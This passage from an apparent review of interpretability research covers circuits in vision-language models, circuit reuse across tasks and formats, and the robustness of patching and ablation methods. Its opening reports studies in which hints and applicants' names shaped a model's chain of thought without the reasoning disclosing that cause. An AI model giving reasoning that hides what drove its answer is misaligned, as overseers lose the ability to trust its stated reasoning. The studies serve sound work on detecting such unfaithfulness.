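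They then removed the hint from the prompt, cut the chain off after each sentence in turn, and let the model continue from each cut 100 times. The share of continuations that gave the professor's suggested answer usually rose gradually along the chain. If the model had written sound reasoning and only switched to that answer at the end, the early sentences should have made no difference. The hint had influenced many small choices, such as which facts to recall and whether to backtrack. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint.

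Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, in contrast to the view that a model settles on an answer first and then invents a justification. They note that hints fail to change the answer more than 80% of the time, which would be surprising if the model simply adopted them. But they selected questions on which the hint worked, so their results only describe how successful hints work. A gradual rise could also occur if the model had settled on the answer early and then justified it one sentence at a time.

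A similar bias appeared when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants with identical CVs but different names. Its chains of thought almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender, but differences in the points they raised, such as whether an applicant was overqualified, statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and white men. The effect was significant for five of the eight CVs. The chains thus contained much of the bias without revealing its cause, even if every sentence in them was true.

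Internal evidence can help identify that cause. In Llama 2, tracing showed that some attention heads take the answer from the question even when it also appears in the written steps. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's suggested answer, the attribution graph linked the suggestion directly to the number the model wrote. Resampling could show that the suggestion matters, but not how the model combines it with the rest of the problem. But the graph covers only one token, and a subtle bias like the one Macar and colleagues found may be spread over a hundred sentences.

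## Reasoning about images and other non-text input

Many language models, called vision-language models, also accept images. To count the trees in a picture, such a model first has to extract information from the image. It may then use the same mechanisms as it does for text, or separate ones.

### From pixels to tokens

In the most common design, a pretrained image encoder splits the image into small square patches and turns them into vectors. An adapter then converts each vector into the format the language model uses for words. LLaVA, an open model built on the text model Vicuna, divides an image into 24 × 24 patches, which gives 576 image tokens. The language model processes these together with the question's tokens.

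Models with other designs need different tools. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a separate adaptation of activation patching for each of four model families. Llama 3.2 Vision, for example, takes in images through dedicated attention layers instead of adding them to the token sequence.

Patching is also harder because image tokens have no fixed meaning. A text template can always have a landmark's name as its fourth token, but in photographs the landmark can be anywhere and cover any number of image patches, so a token in one image has no natural counterpart in another. Changing one fact in a photograph is also harder than changing one word in a sentence, so researchers often mirror the photograph, which swaps left and right, or use drawings of coloured shapes.

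Adding noise avoids the need for matched images, but Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that noise on all 576 image tokens disrupted LLaVA so much that restoring a few layers revealed little. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* still uses this kind of noise. Even where such noise works, it is as imprecise as ablation because it removes all information about the picture at once.

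### Two routes from the image to the answer

Basu and colleagues changed the question rather than the image. With a photograph of the Space Needle, the answer to "Which city is this building located in?" is "Seattle". Replacing "this building" with "Taj Mahal" makes the picture irrelevant. They then copied activations from the original run into the run with the changed question and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. MLPs in layers 1–4 of LLaVA had the largest effect, whereas in the underlying text model, tested on text versions of the questions, the largest effect came from MLPs in layers 4–7.

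They conclude that LLaVA retrieves facts from these early layers. But the two prompts use different words, so restoring an early layer may only restore the meaning of "this building", and later layers may then look up the city. An editing experiment gives their conclusion some further support. Changing one early MLP layer raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.07 to 0.82 on about 450 questions that LLaVA had got wrong, and editing later layers worked less well. Attention measurements suggested that information travels from the last 36 or so image tokens to "this building", and from there to the end of the question.

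*Understanding Multimodal LLMs* (Yu and Ananiadou, 2024) reports a more direct route from image to answer in LLaVA, which was asked for the colours of animals in photographs. Attention heads in later layers compared the animal in the question with the content of each image patch and copied the colour from matching patches to the last token. When the question named a different animal, attention to the 20 most important patches fell from 0.81 to 0.56. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when a sentence such as "Dog is brown" replaced the picture. Heads were ranked by their direct contribution to the answer, so the rankings can miss heads that act through later components.

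Both routes exist, according to Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B pairs of images with the same question but different answers. While the model processed one image, they replaced the activations at the question's words, in every layer, with those from the other. The image tokens and the question then carried information about different pictures, and the answer revealed which of them the model relied on:

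| Task | Answers that followed the question's words, coloured shapes | Answers that followed the question's words, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0% | 3% |
| Locating one object relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Locating an object within the picture | 0% | 90% |

The model therefore names objects by reading the image tokens directly, but works out spatial relations through the words of the question. Salazar and colleagues suggest that it switches routes on the third task because photographs contain other objects, so it first has to find the right one. When the prompt listed the possible answers, the model relied more on the question's words to name objects.

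Earlier studies had disagreed about the route, partly because they blocked attention between tokens and checked whether the model could still answer. When Salazar and colleagues disrupted the direct route, the model switched to the one through the question and performed just as well. Blocking attention can therefore reveal a backup route instead of the one the model normally uses.

### The same task in pictures and in text

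Models usually do worse with an image than with text containing the same information. To find out why, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) created a text version and an image version of each of the five tasks used in *Same Task, Different Circuits*. For counting, the text version lists seven objects and the image version shows them. The other four tasks were to solve a written or pictured calculation, name the colour of an object from its place in a row, recall a fact about a person or landmark, and judge whether a scene was happy, sad or neutral. The researchers checked every counting image by hand because image generators often draw the wrong number of objects.

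| Task | Qwen2-VL-7B, text / image | Pixtral-12B, text / image | Gemma-3-12B, text / image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 79% / 71% | 49% / 66% | 89% / 73% |
| Arithmetic | 99% / 68% | 26% / 23% | 99% / 88% |
| Colour by position | 87% / 74% | 77% / 81% | 76% / 46% |
| Factual recall | 74% / 68% | 83% / 45% | 81% / 67% |
| Sentiment | 97% / 93% | 98% / 70% | 99% / 93% |

Pixtral did better with images than with text on two tasks, but text gave better results in the other 13 comparisons. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) reports a much larger gap on counting, 2.8% with images and 60.4% with text. However, its text version states the fact shown in the image, so the model probably didn't need to count.

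Nikankin and colleagues used attribution patching to score every attention head and MLP neuron at each token position. They then built each circuit by adding the highest-scoring components until its faithfulness exceeded 80%. On average, this took 7% of the components for text and 15% for images, which have more tokens.

They divided each circuit into three parts: the components at the data (the picture or the text that replaces it), those at the question, and those at the last token, where the model produces its answer. For each part, they measured

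overlap = components in both circuits / components in either circuit

and rescaled the result so that 0 is the overlap of random circuits of the same size and 1 is a perfect match. The average was close to 0 for the data, 12% for the question and 38% for the last token. Across the whole circuits, it was 18%.

The researchers then exchanged parts between the two circuits. For example, they ran an image prompt with the question components from the text circuit in place of those from the image circuit. Faithfulness stayed high when they exchanged the question parts or the last-token parts, but fell to the level obtained with random components when they exchanged the data parts.

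So the 12% overlap at the question is weak evidence of separate mechanisms. If two sets of components barely overlap and either set works, the model probably has spare components, and the search may have picked different ones for each version. The exchange is also limited evidence, because two sets can support the same answers through different calculations.

Image and text processing differ most clearly at the data tokens. Activations at image tokens come to resemble those for the matching words, but mostly in later layers, after the question's tokens have collected information from the image. Nikankin and colleagues therefore tried back-patching, which had also improved answers to two-hop questions. They copied the image tokens' activations from later layers into earlier ones. Accuracy on images rose by an average of 4.6 percentage points, closing about 32% of the gap with text.

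Pixtral gained 17.8 points on sentiment, but Qwen2-VL gained only 0.3 on factual recall. The reported gains may also be somewhat too high, because they are the best results from many combinations of layers. Extra computation alone doesn't seem to explain them, since back-patching text tokens helped less in about 79% of settings. But late alignment cannot fully explain the gap. Gemma's image activations resemble the matching words through most of the model, yet its accuracy on the colour task still drops from 76% to 46%.

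In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) also argue that models use image information late. In PaliGemma-3B, moving image activations from layers 2–4 to layers 15–17 hardly changed the output. They infer that image activations barely change from layer to layer, but the same result would occur if the last layers used little information from the image tokens.

### Left and right

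Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, examined how a model transfers an object's position from the image to the question. They ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, then swapped some of the activations between the two runs. Swapping activations at the image tokens affected the answer in early layers, while swapping them at the text tokens affected it in later layers. Swapping them only at the words for the objects, such as "dog", affected the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. The model therefore seems to attach an object's position to the word for that object.

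To isolate this information, they placed objects in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid and recorded the activation at the object's name:

spatial ID of a cell = average over objects of (activation with the object in that cell − the same object's average over all 16 cells)

The subtraction removes what is specific to the object and leaves its position. Across 11 models, adding spatial IDs chosen to reverse the answer succeeded in a median of just over 64% of cases, while random vectors of the same length reversed it in 29.5%. Adding even a random vector therefore changes some answers, but position accounts for much of the effect.

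Spatial IDs also help explain some mistakes. In LLaVA 1.5, moving an object's ID up or down changed whether the model placed the object in front or behind, so the model seems to confuse height with depth. When LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision got left and right wrong, the IDs tended to be wrong too, which suggests that the error came before reasoning about positions. Kang and colleagues trained a small Qwen2 model with an extra reward for correct IDs. It reached 91% accuracy on spatial questions, compared with 85% after the same amount of ordinary training.

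A model can represent a position without using it. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) finds that directions derived from early layers affect the answer only in layers 12 to 32, and that the effect depends on the prompt and the token position.

*Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) examines an earlier stage, the image encoder. It edits the encoder's position code without changing the content, and traces the left-right distinction to the layers where every patch can attend to the whole image. Mirroring the position code also impaired counting, so the edit affected more than direction. The paper proposes that this code shapes the image tokens and that the language model carries the direction through to the answer, but it does not test the whole chain.

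Studies disagree somewhat about which tokens matter most. *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which image tokens, rather than words, carried most of the spatial information. The mirror experiment suggests that both views can be right at different depths in the model.

Models trained only on text also represent spatial relations. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) finds linear directions for above, below, left and right in Llama 3.2 3B, using sentences such as "the watch is to the right of the radio". Since these sentences name the relation, a probe could succeed by detecting the word "right", so the paper's interventions along the directions are a more useful test than probing.

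### Binding colours to shapes

To describe a red square and a blue circle, a model must keep track of which colour belongs to which shape. In text, models attach matching tags to the members of a pair. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that Qwen2-VL-7B tags each object with its position in the picture.

The model had to complete captions such as "This is an image with a red square and a". The researchers replaced the outputs of attention heads at the last token with those from a second image, in which the square and the circle had swapped places. If a head carries the position of the missing object, the circle, this patch should direct the model to the square in the original image and change the answer to "red". Heads with this effect were mainly in layers 18 to 21, while heads that carried the object's colour were mainly in layers 21 to 27. So the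 model first locates the object and then retrieves its features from that position.

In another test, they asked the model for the colour of a shape and swapped the position tags of two objects, using the average difference between the two positions. They changed only the image tokens' key vectors, which affect where heads attend. When they made this change in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour in 93% to 99% of cases.

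Models make more binding errors when objects share colours and shapes. On a 4 × 4 grid, accuracy was 79% with distinct objects and 59% with similar ones, which also had weaker position tags. Replacing the last token's activation with the average for the same position from images of distinct objects raised accuracy to 70%. This supports the idea that weak tags cause errors, but the replacement also supplies the position to describe, which the model was supposed to work out itself.

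*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) reports that a probe given the full set of image tokens can recover almost perfectly which features belong together. The tokens may therefore contain this information even when a model fails to use it, although the probe could be computing some of the binding itself.

### Video

Kang and colleagues extended their method to video by reversing the order of the frames instead of mirroring an image. They extracted temporal IDs from synthetic eight-frame clips and added them to the activations of LLaVA-Video on real clips. IDs from later frames made the answer "after" more likely, and IDs from earlier frames made "before" more likely. VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5 have similar IDs, although the three models don't all receive information about time in the same form. The experiments used simple questions about the order in which things appear, and the results were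 noisier than for images.

### Which methods carry over

Researchers can average activations to isolate a tag, then add or exchange it, in images much as they do in text. Back-patching also works for images with little change. Yu and Ananiadou compared image tokens with LLaVA's vocabulary, a method related to the logit lens, and found that even before the first layer of the language model, the important patches matched the right animal and colour much better than random patches did.

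Feature tracing works in at least some cases. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), suppressing features for Mars and activating features for Earth changed the output to concepts related to Earth. Researchers still have to group the features by hand.

Methods that rely on matching positions are less suitable for images. Nikankin and colleagues had to ignore position when they compared the data parts of their circuits, because no word corresponds to a single image patch.

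### One mechanism or several?

These results could mean that a model has one reasoning mechanism that takes input from both the image encoder and text. Alternatively, the model may have separate mechanisms for images and text, whose outputs combine only shortly before the answer.

The exchangeable circuit parts are the best evidence for a shared mechanism, because they cover five tasks and three models. The shared colour heads in LLaVA are less surprising, since its developers started from an already trained text model. The tags for position and binding resemble those in text, but similar solutions can develop separately. However, models process the image itself in a clearly different way from text, and object names can reach the answer without passing through the question's words.

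The evidence best fits an account in which models extract information from images in a way specific to images but, at least on simple tasks, then handle the question and produce the answer much as they do with text. It is unclear whether this holds for harder visual reasoning. Nikankin and colleagues used only simple tasks with one-word answers because the open models available in 2025 struggled with anything more complex.

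Patching activations between the text and image versions of a task would be a more direct test. Suppose a text lists three trees and a picture shows two. If the model represents the count in a common form, moving the relevant activation from the text run to the image run should change the answer to three. The patch would have to come before the model's answer is fixed.

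## Whether different tasks and formats use the same circuits

Most circuit studies explain one task at a time. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) points out that if models handled every task with its own circuit, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model. Researchers therefore compare circuits between tasks and between formats of the same task, such as "2 + 5" and "two plus five".

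### Two measures of similarity

Structural overlap, as in the comparison of image and text circuits, is the number of shared units (heads, neurons or connections) divided by the number of units that are in at least one of the two circuits. Two circuits of 100 neurons that share 25 contain 175 different neurons, so their overlap is 25/175, or about 0.14, although each shares a quarter of its neurons with the other. Two random selections of 1% of a model's neurons would have an expected overlap of only about 0.005.

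Cross-task faithfulness measures how well the circuit for one task supports another. To test task B's circuit on task A, researchers run a clean prompt from A, leave B's circuit intact and replace everything else with activations from A's corrupted prompt:

cross-task faithfulness = (score with B's circuit − corrupted score) / (clean score − corrupted score)

If the logit difference is 5 on the clean prompt, −5 on the corrupted one and 3 with B's circuit, the result is (3 − (−5)) / (5 − (−5)) = 0.8. All the activations come from task A, and only the list of components comes from task B.

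Circuit overlap and cross-task faithfulness can give different answers. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared five tasks that test the form of language, such as grammar, with five that test its use, such as reasoning and factual knowledge. In five models, the circuits for the two groups overlapped little, but so did the circuits for different grammar and word-form tasks. By this measure, there was no single language circuit. Cross-task faithfulness did separate the groups, because circuits supported other tasks in their own group better than they supported tasks in the other group.

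### Early evidence of reuse

Merullo and colleagues compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model completes a sentence with the name that has appeared only once, as in the earlier example about John and Mary. In the other, it is given a list of coloured objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and gives the colour of one of them. Of the 32 attention heads that appeared in either circuit, 25 (78%) appeared in both.

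In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer from the prompt. The tasks differ mainly in the heads that act between these two steps. In the name task, three inhibition heads direct the copying heads away from the repeated name. In the colour task, three other heads give the copying heads information about which object the question refers to. Preventing those three heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, about the same as choosing at random among the three colours.

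The inhibition heads were also active in the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence of reuse than the overlap alone. However, both tasks consist of copying one of several words from the prompt, so reuse is less surprising than it would be between tasks like arithmetic and deduction. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) studied modular structure in transformer language models more broadly.

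### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They sorted the tasks into four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks:

- **Language:** for example, choosing "is" or "are" after "the key" or "the keys".
- **Formal reasoning:** arithmetic, logic and predicting the output of computer code.
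- **Physical reasoning:** for example, whether a rubber duck floats or sinks.
- **Social reasoning:** for example, how someone feels after winning or losing a competition.

They used attribution patching to score the MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, and kept the top 0.1% for each task, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They included only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. The average overlap was 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains. A clustering algorithm that was not given the domains sorted the tasks into four groups that nearly matched them.

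The researchers then tested whether the neurons for one task matter for another. They replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a version of the second task with a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy loss within domain | Accuracy loss in other domains |
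|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference in accuracy loss was not statistically significant for social reasoning. The losses are also large partly because the replacement activations push the model towards a wrong answer. When Han and colleagues used average activations instead in one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, disrupting a domain's neurons lowered accuracy in that domain by 8.0 points for formal reasoning and by less than 2 for physical and social reasoning. Accuracy fell even less in other domains, so the pattern remained, but the model kept most of its accuracy without these neurons.

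The separation between domains also depends on how many neurons count as part of a circuit. When circuits included the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Ablating the top 5% in Qwen2.5-32B lowered scores by 16.6 points even on tasks from other domains. The domains therefore differ most in their highest-ranked neurons and share many of the less important ones.

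Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, which could produce the same grouping without any shared reasoning. To test this, the researchers also grouped the tasks by prompt similarity, using four different measures. They compared each grouping with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The grouping based on neurons scored 0.78, while the best grouping based on prompt similarity scored 0.39. Domain still helped predict neuron overlap after they accounted for any one of the four measures, though it helped least after they accounted for the measure that compares the meanings of whole sentences.

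Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on GPT-2 small, which did well on the language tasks but very badly on the rest. Its neurons separated language from everything else, but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another. They conclude that the separation appears only in models that can solve the tasks. The comparison gives this some support, but GPT-2 is also about 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, and it usually ranked the same answer higher for both prompts in a pair, so attribution patching had little to measure.

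Neither control accounts for similarities in the answers. Neurons at the last token may help produce a certain kind of answer, and seven of the nine physical tasks share a template with two solved examples. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) finds that attention heads selected on a symbolic task also affect natural-language versions, but acknowledges that these heads may process the answer rather than weigh evidence, since both kinds of prompt call for "yes" or "no". This explanation fits the neurons shared by mathematics and code less well, because the answers to the code problems are often words.

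Overlap within a domain may also be higher when the tasks are very similar. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". This may be partly why Han and colleagues found a shared set of language neurons while Hanna and colleagues found little overlap. Earlier, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) located neurons selective for language and showed that language tasks depend on them, but they had mixed results when they extended the approach to reasoning. They selected neurons by what the neurons respond to, whereas attribution patching selects them by their estimated effect on the answer.

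The largest gap is that Han and colleagues compared only MLP neurons across the 46 tasks, so they could have missed the attention-based matching that binding and belief tracking seem to share. Their results support the claim that social reasoning uses separate neurons, but not that it uses a fully separate mechanism.

### Sums in digits and in words

People who can solve "2 + 5" can also solve "two plus five". De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, tested whether this is true of 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave them 2,000 additions and subtractions with two- and three-digit numbers, in digits and in three languages. For each format, they took the top 1% of MLP neurons as the circuit:

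| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 |

Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit were more accurate in English, with a correlation of 0.75. The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not significant for Italian.

To predict whether a model will solve a particular problem, de Varda and colleagues measured how strongly the problem engages the digit circuit:

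circuit loading = sum of the problem's attribution scores over the neurons in the digit circuit

When loading was low, the answer was almost always wrong. A correct answer was more likely when loading was high but still uncertain, presumably because a model can engage the right neurons and still make a mistake elsewhere. Actual patching gave similar results to the attribution scores. In 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, the model was more often right when the digit circuit had more effect on the answer.

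Loading needs no labelled answers, and in Llama 3.1 8B it predicted correctness at least as well as two probes trained on digit problems. A simpler measure, the model's uncertainty about its next token, did about as well as loading in English and better in the other two languages. In Spanish, uncertainty accounted for 20.4% of the variation in correctness, compared with 5.3% for loading. Loading still added some information in all three languages.

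Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, report similar circuits for digits and words. They studied five models with up to about 8 billion parameters on three-term calculations such as "2 * 1 + 3", and compared connections between heads and MLPs instead of neurons. These are the cross-task faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, using the top 2.5% of connections:

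| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Spelling out a sum | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | −0.01 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The circuits for digits and words are nearly interchangeable. But in the spelling task, the model only writes "2 * 1 + 3" in words, without calculating, and the circuit for this task still recovers 0.48 on sums in digits, compared with 0.60 for the digit circuit. Part of what the two formats share may therefore be reading the expression, not doing the calculation. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the spelling circuit contains unnecessary connections. When they kept only enough connections for each circuit to reach a faithfulness of 0.85 on its own task, the spelling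 circuit transferred less well.

Naganna and colleagues found neurons shared between symbols, word problems and Python code. The overlap peaked at around 50 to 100 neurons per layer and fell as the researchers added lower-ranked ones. For addition and subtraction, keeping only about 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the performance, with attention and the early layers left intact. In all three formats, a linear probe could first read the answer at the same layer, which was layer 19 in Llama 3 8B.

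### Why the results on format differ

The two studies disagree less than they appear to. An overlap of 0.145 is low, but it is nearly 30 times what random selection would give. Kisako and colleagues also found generally low structural overlap, and they describe the overlap between digits and words only as relatively high. Their main evidence for similar circuits is cross-task faithfulness, which de Varda and colleagues did not measure.

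The choice of units probably explains some of the remaining difference between the findings. The comparison of connections treats a whole MLP as one component, so digits and words could share every connection even if they used entirely different neurons within each MLP. But this cannot be the full explanation, because Naganna and colleagues compared neurons and found a shared set that was enough for the calculation.

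The choice of threshold seems to matter less. The overlap that Naganna and colleagues measured peaked at roughly 0.4% to 0.7% of the neurons in a layer, close to the 1% that de Varda and colleagues used. Kisako and colleagues saw the same broad pattern with 2.5% and 5% of connections.

Problem difficulty is a more likely cause of the low overlap. De Varda and colleagues based each circuit on all the problems, and their models got most of the problems written in words wrong. The overlap may be low because it compares successful calculations in digits with mostly failed ones in words. Naganna and colleagues used only problems that the models solved. Han and colleagues did too, and they report that sums in digits and in words use the same neurons. Kisako and colleagues used calculations with no number above 50, and Qwen3-8B solved 77% of them in words.

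Two further results complicate this explanation. Qwen3-1.7B solved only 45% of the sums written in words, yet its circuits for digits and words each supported the other's task almost as well as their own. When de Varda and colleagues balanced the problems so that Llama 3.1 8B answered 80% correctly in every format, loading on any format's circuit predicted correctness in every other format. They interpret this as evidence of a single arithmetic circuit that the formats engage to different degrees. They did not report the overlap for the balanced samples, which would show directly how much of the difference comes from difficulty.

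### Language and arithmetic

In the table for Qwen3-8B, the arithmetic circuits do not support subject–verb agreement, which fits the separation between language and formal reasoning in the 46-task study. But the agreement circuit recovers 0.24 on sums, so the separation is weaker in that direction.

Kisako and colleagues also looked for shared circuits where language and arithmetic are most alike. A model has to recognise that "2 * 5" comes first in "6 + 2 * 5", and that "many students" forms a unit in "many students study", whose main word it must then name. In Qwen3-8B, the expression circuit scored 0.14 on sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit. On expressions, the sentence circuit scored 0.18 and the expression circuit scored 0.57.

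This is evidence against a shared circuit for analysing structure, but the expression task may not reflect how models calculate. The circuit for sums in digits scored 0.36 on that task, only slightly above the agreement circuit's 0.31. Kisako and colleagues suggest that models may rely on something like the bag of heuristics instead of working out the order of operations as a separate step.

### What low overlap means

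Low overlap shows that the search selected mostly different units for two tasks, but the model may still reason about them in the same way. The units may be interchangeable, as they largely were in the question parts of the image and text circuits. Overlap also counts every unit equally, so it can be low even when a few shared connections account for much of the circuits' effect, as Kisako and colleagues point out.

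The evidence for separate mechanisms is stronger when ablating one task's circuit doesn't impair performance on the other task. Han and colleagues found this for most pairs of tasks from different domains. Even then, two sets of neurons could carry out the same procedure on different content, much as the small models that combined stored facts kept copies of the same fact in lower and upper layers.

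High overlap is also ambiguous, because one neuron can do different things in different tasks. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can tell whether two formats engage the same neurons, but not what those neurons compute.

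## How reliable the methods are

Most of the evidence for the mechanisms described so far comes from interventions. An intervention's result can depend on details of the setup, and the intervention can push a model into a state it never reaches on its own. Even a sound result may fit more than one explanation.

Researchers have studied many of these problems in one circuit, which GPT-2 small uses to supply the missing name in the earlier sentences about John and Mary. Kevin Wang and colleagues described this name circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023).

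### Results that depend on the set-up

Kevin Wang and colleagues tested the name circuit by replacing the output of every component outside it with that component's average output over sentences with unrelated names. The circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes. The score rose when they ablated connections instead of whole components. It fell when they ablated at every token position instead of only where the circuit leaves a component out, and when they used activations from one other prompt instead of an average. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

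A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit alone gives 2 on both. Averaging first gives 2/2.5 = 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Kevin Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by dividing first.

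These scores conflict less than they seem to, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that a compiler builds from a known program. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero (zero ablation) destroys the positions, but copying its value from another input (patching) leaves them intact, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. Three automated search methods had seemed to make mistakes on two such models, but they recovered the circuits perfectly once the researchers defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation that the searches used.

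In the name task, zero ablation tests for the mechanism that makes the model write a name at all, whereas mean ablation leaves that mechanism's effect in place. Faithfulness scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies used the same ablation, metric and prompts.

### Compensation after ablation

When researchers ablate a component, others often partly compensate for it. McGrath and colleagues (2023) called this the Hydra effect, and Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied it systematically. According to the summary of their findings in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), this compensation is incomplete and varies between prompts, and the rescaling of activations before the output layer explains at most 30% of it. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that after ten heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, compensation restored 0.97 logits of the answer's lead,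 of which 0.51 came from remaining components that contributed more than before.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the other components may not be reacting to the damage at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these neurons to values between their activation on a true statement and on its false counterpart, then measured what later components contributed:

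contribution = own part + slope × dose

The dose is 1 in the normal run, 0 halfway between the two statements, and −1 at the value for the opposite statement. Suppose a later neuron contributes its own part, 0.5, plus its slope, −1.5, times the dose. It contributes −1 in the normal run, which counts against the verdict, and 0.5 at a dose of 0. Researchers running an ablation study would measure a rise of 1.5 and call it compensation, although the neuron followed the same rule at both doses.

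Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the contributions at doses in between fairly well (R² from 0.65 to 0.91). In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the rule, all with negative slopes. But Ahmad and colleagues mainly studied one task and chose components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong", so the balance of negative and positive slopes may be different for other tasks and components.

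A small drop after ablation doesn't show that a component is unimportant when the model runs normally. Varying the strength of the intervention, as Ahmad and colleagues did, gives more information than a single deletion.

### Patching one direction

Patching a whole component transfers everything it represents, so researchers often patch only one direction within it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction until patching along it changes the answer as the hypothesis predicts.

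Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The unit h₁ varies with the input but cannot affect the output, and h₂ can affect the output but is 0 for every input. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines h₁ and h₂ equally, uses the difference in h₁ to change both units. The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced h₃.

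They found a similar case in the name task, where GPT-2 small uses information about which name came first. They trained one direction for this information in an MLP layer that contributes little to the name circuit, and another in the residual stream:

| What the patch replaced | Reduction in the logit difference | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
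| The same direction without the part that the layer's output weights ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, yet patching one direction within it weakened that answer considerably.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion and criticise the test in the third row of the table. They applied the test to h₃, the unit that determines the small network's output. Removing the part of h₃'s direction that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this direction gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject h₃ even though it is the right direction.

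That figure depends on leaving the direction at its reduced length. At length 1, the patch gives 5, but the same test on the misleading direction also gives 5. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network at either length. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden units would exchange their roles. They argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

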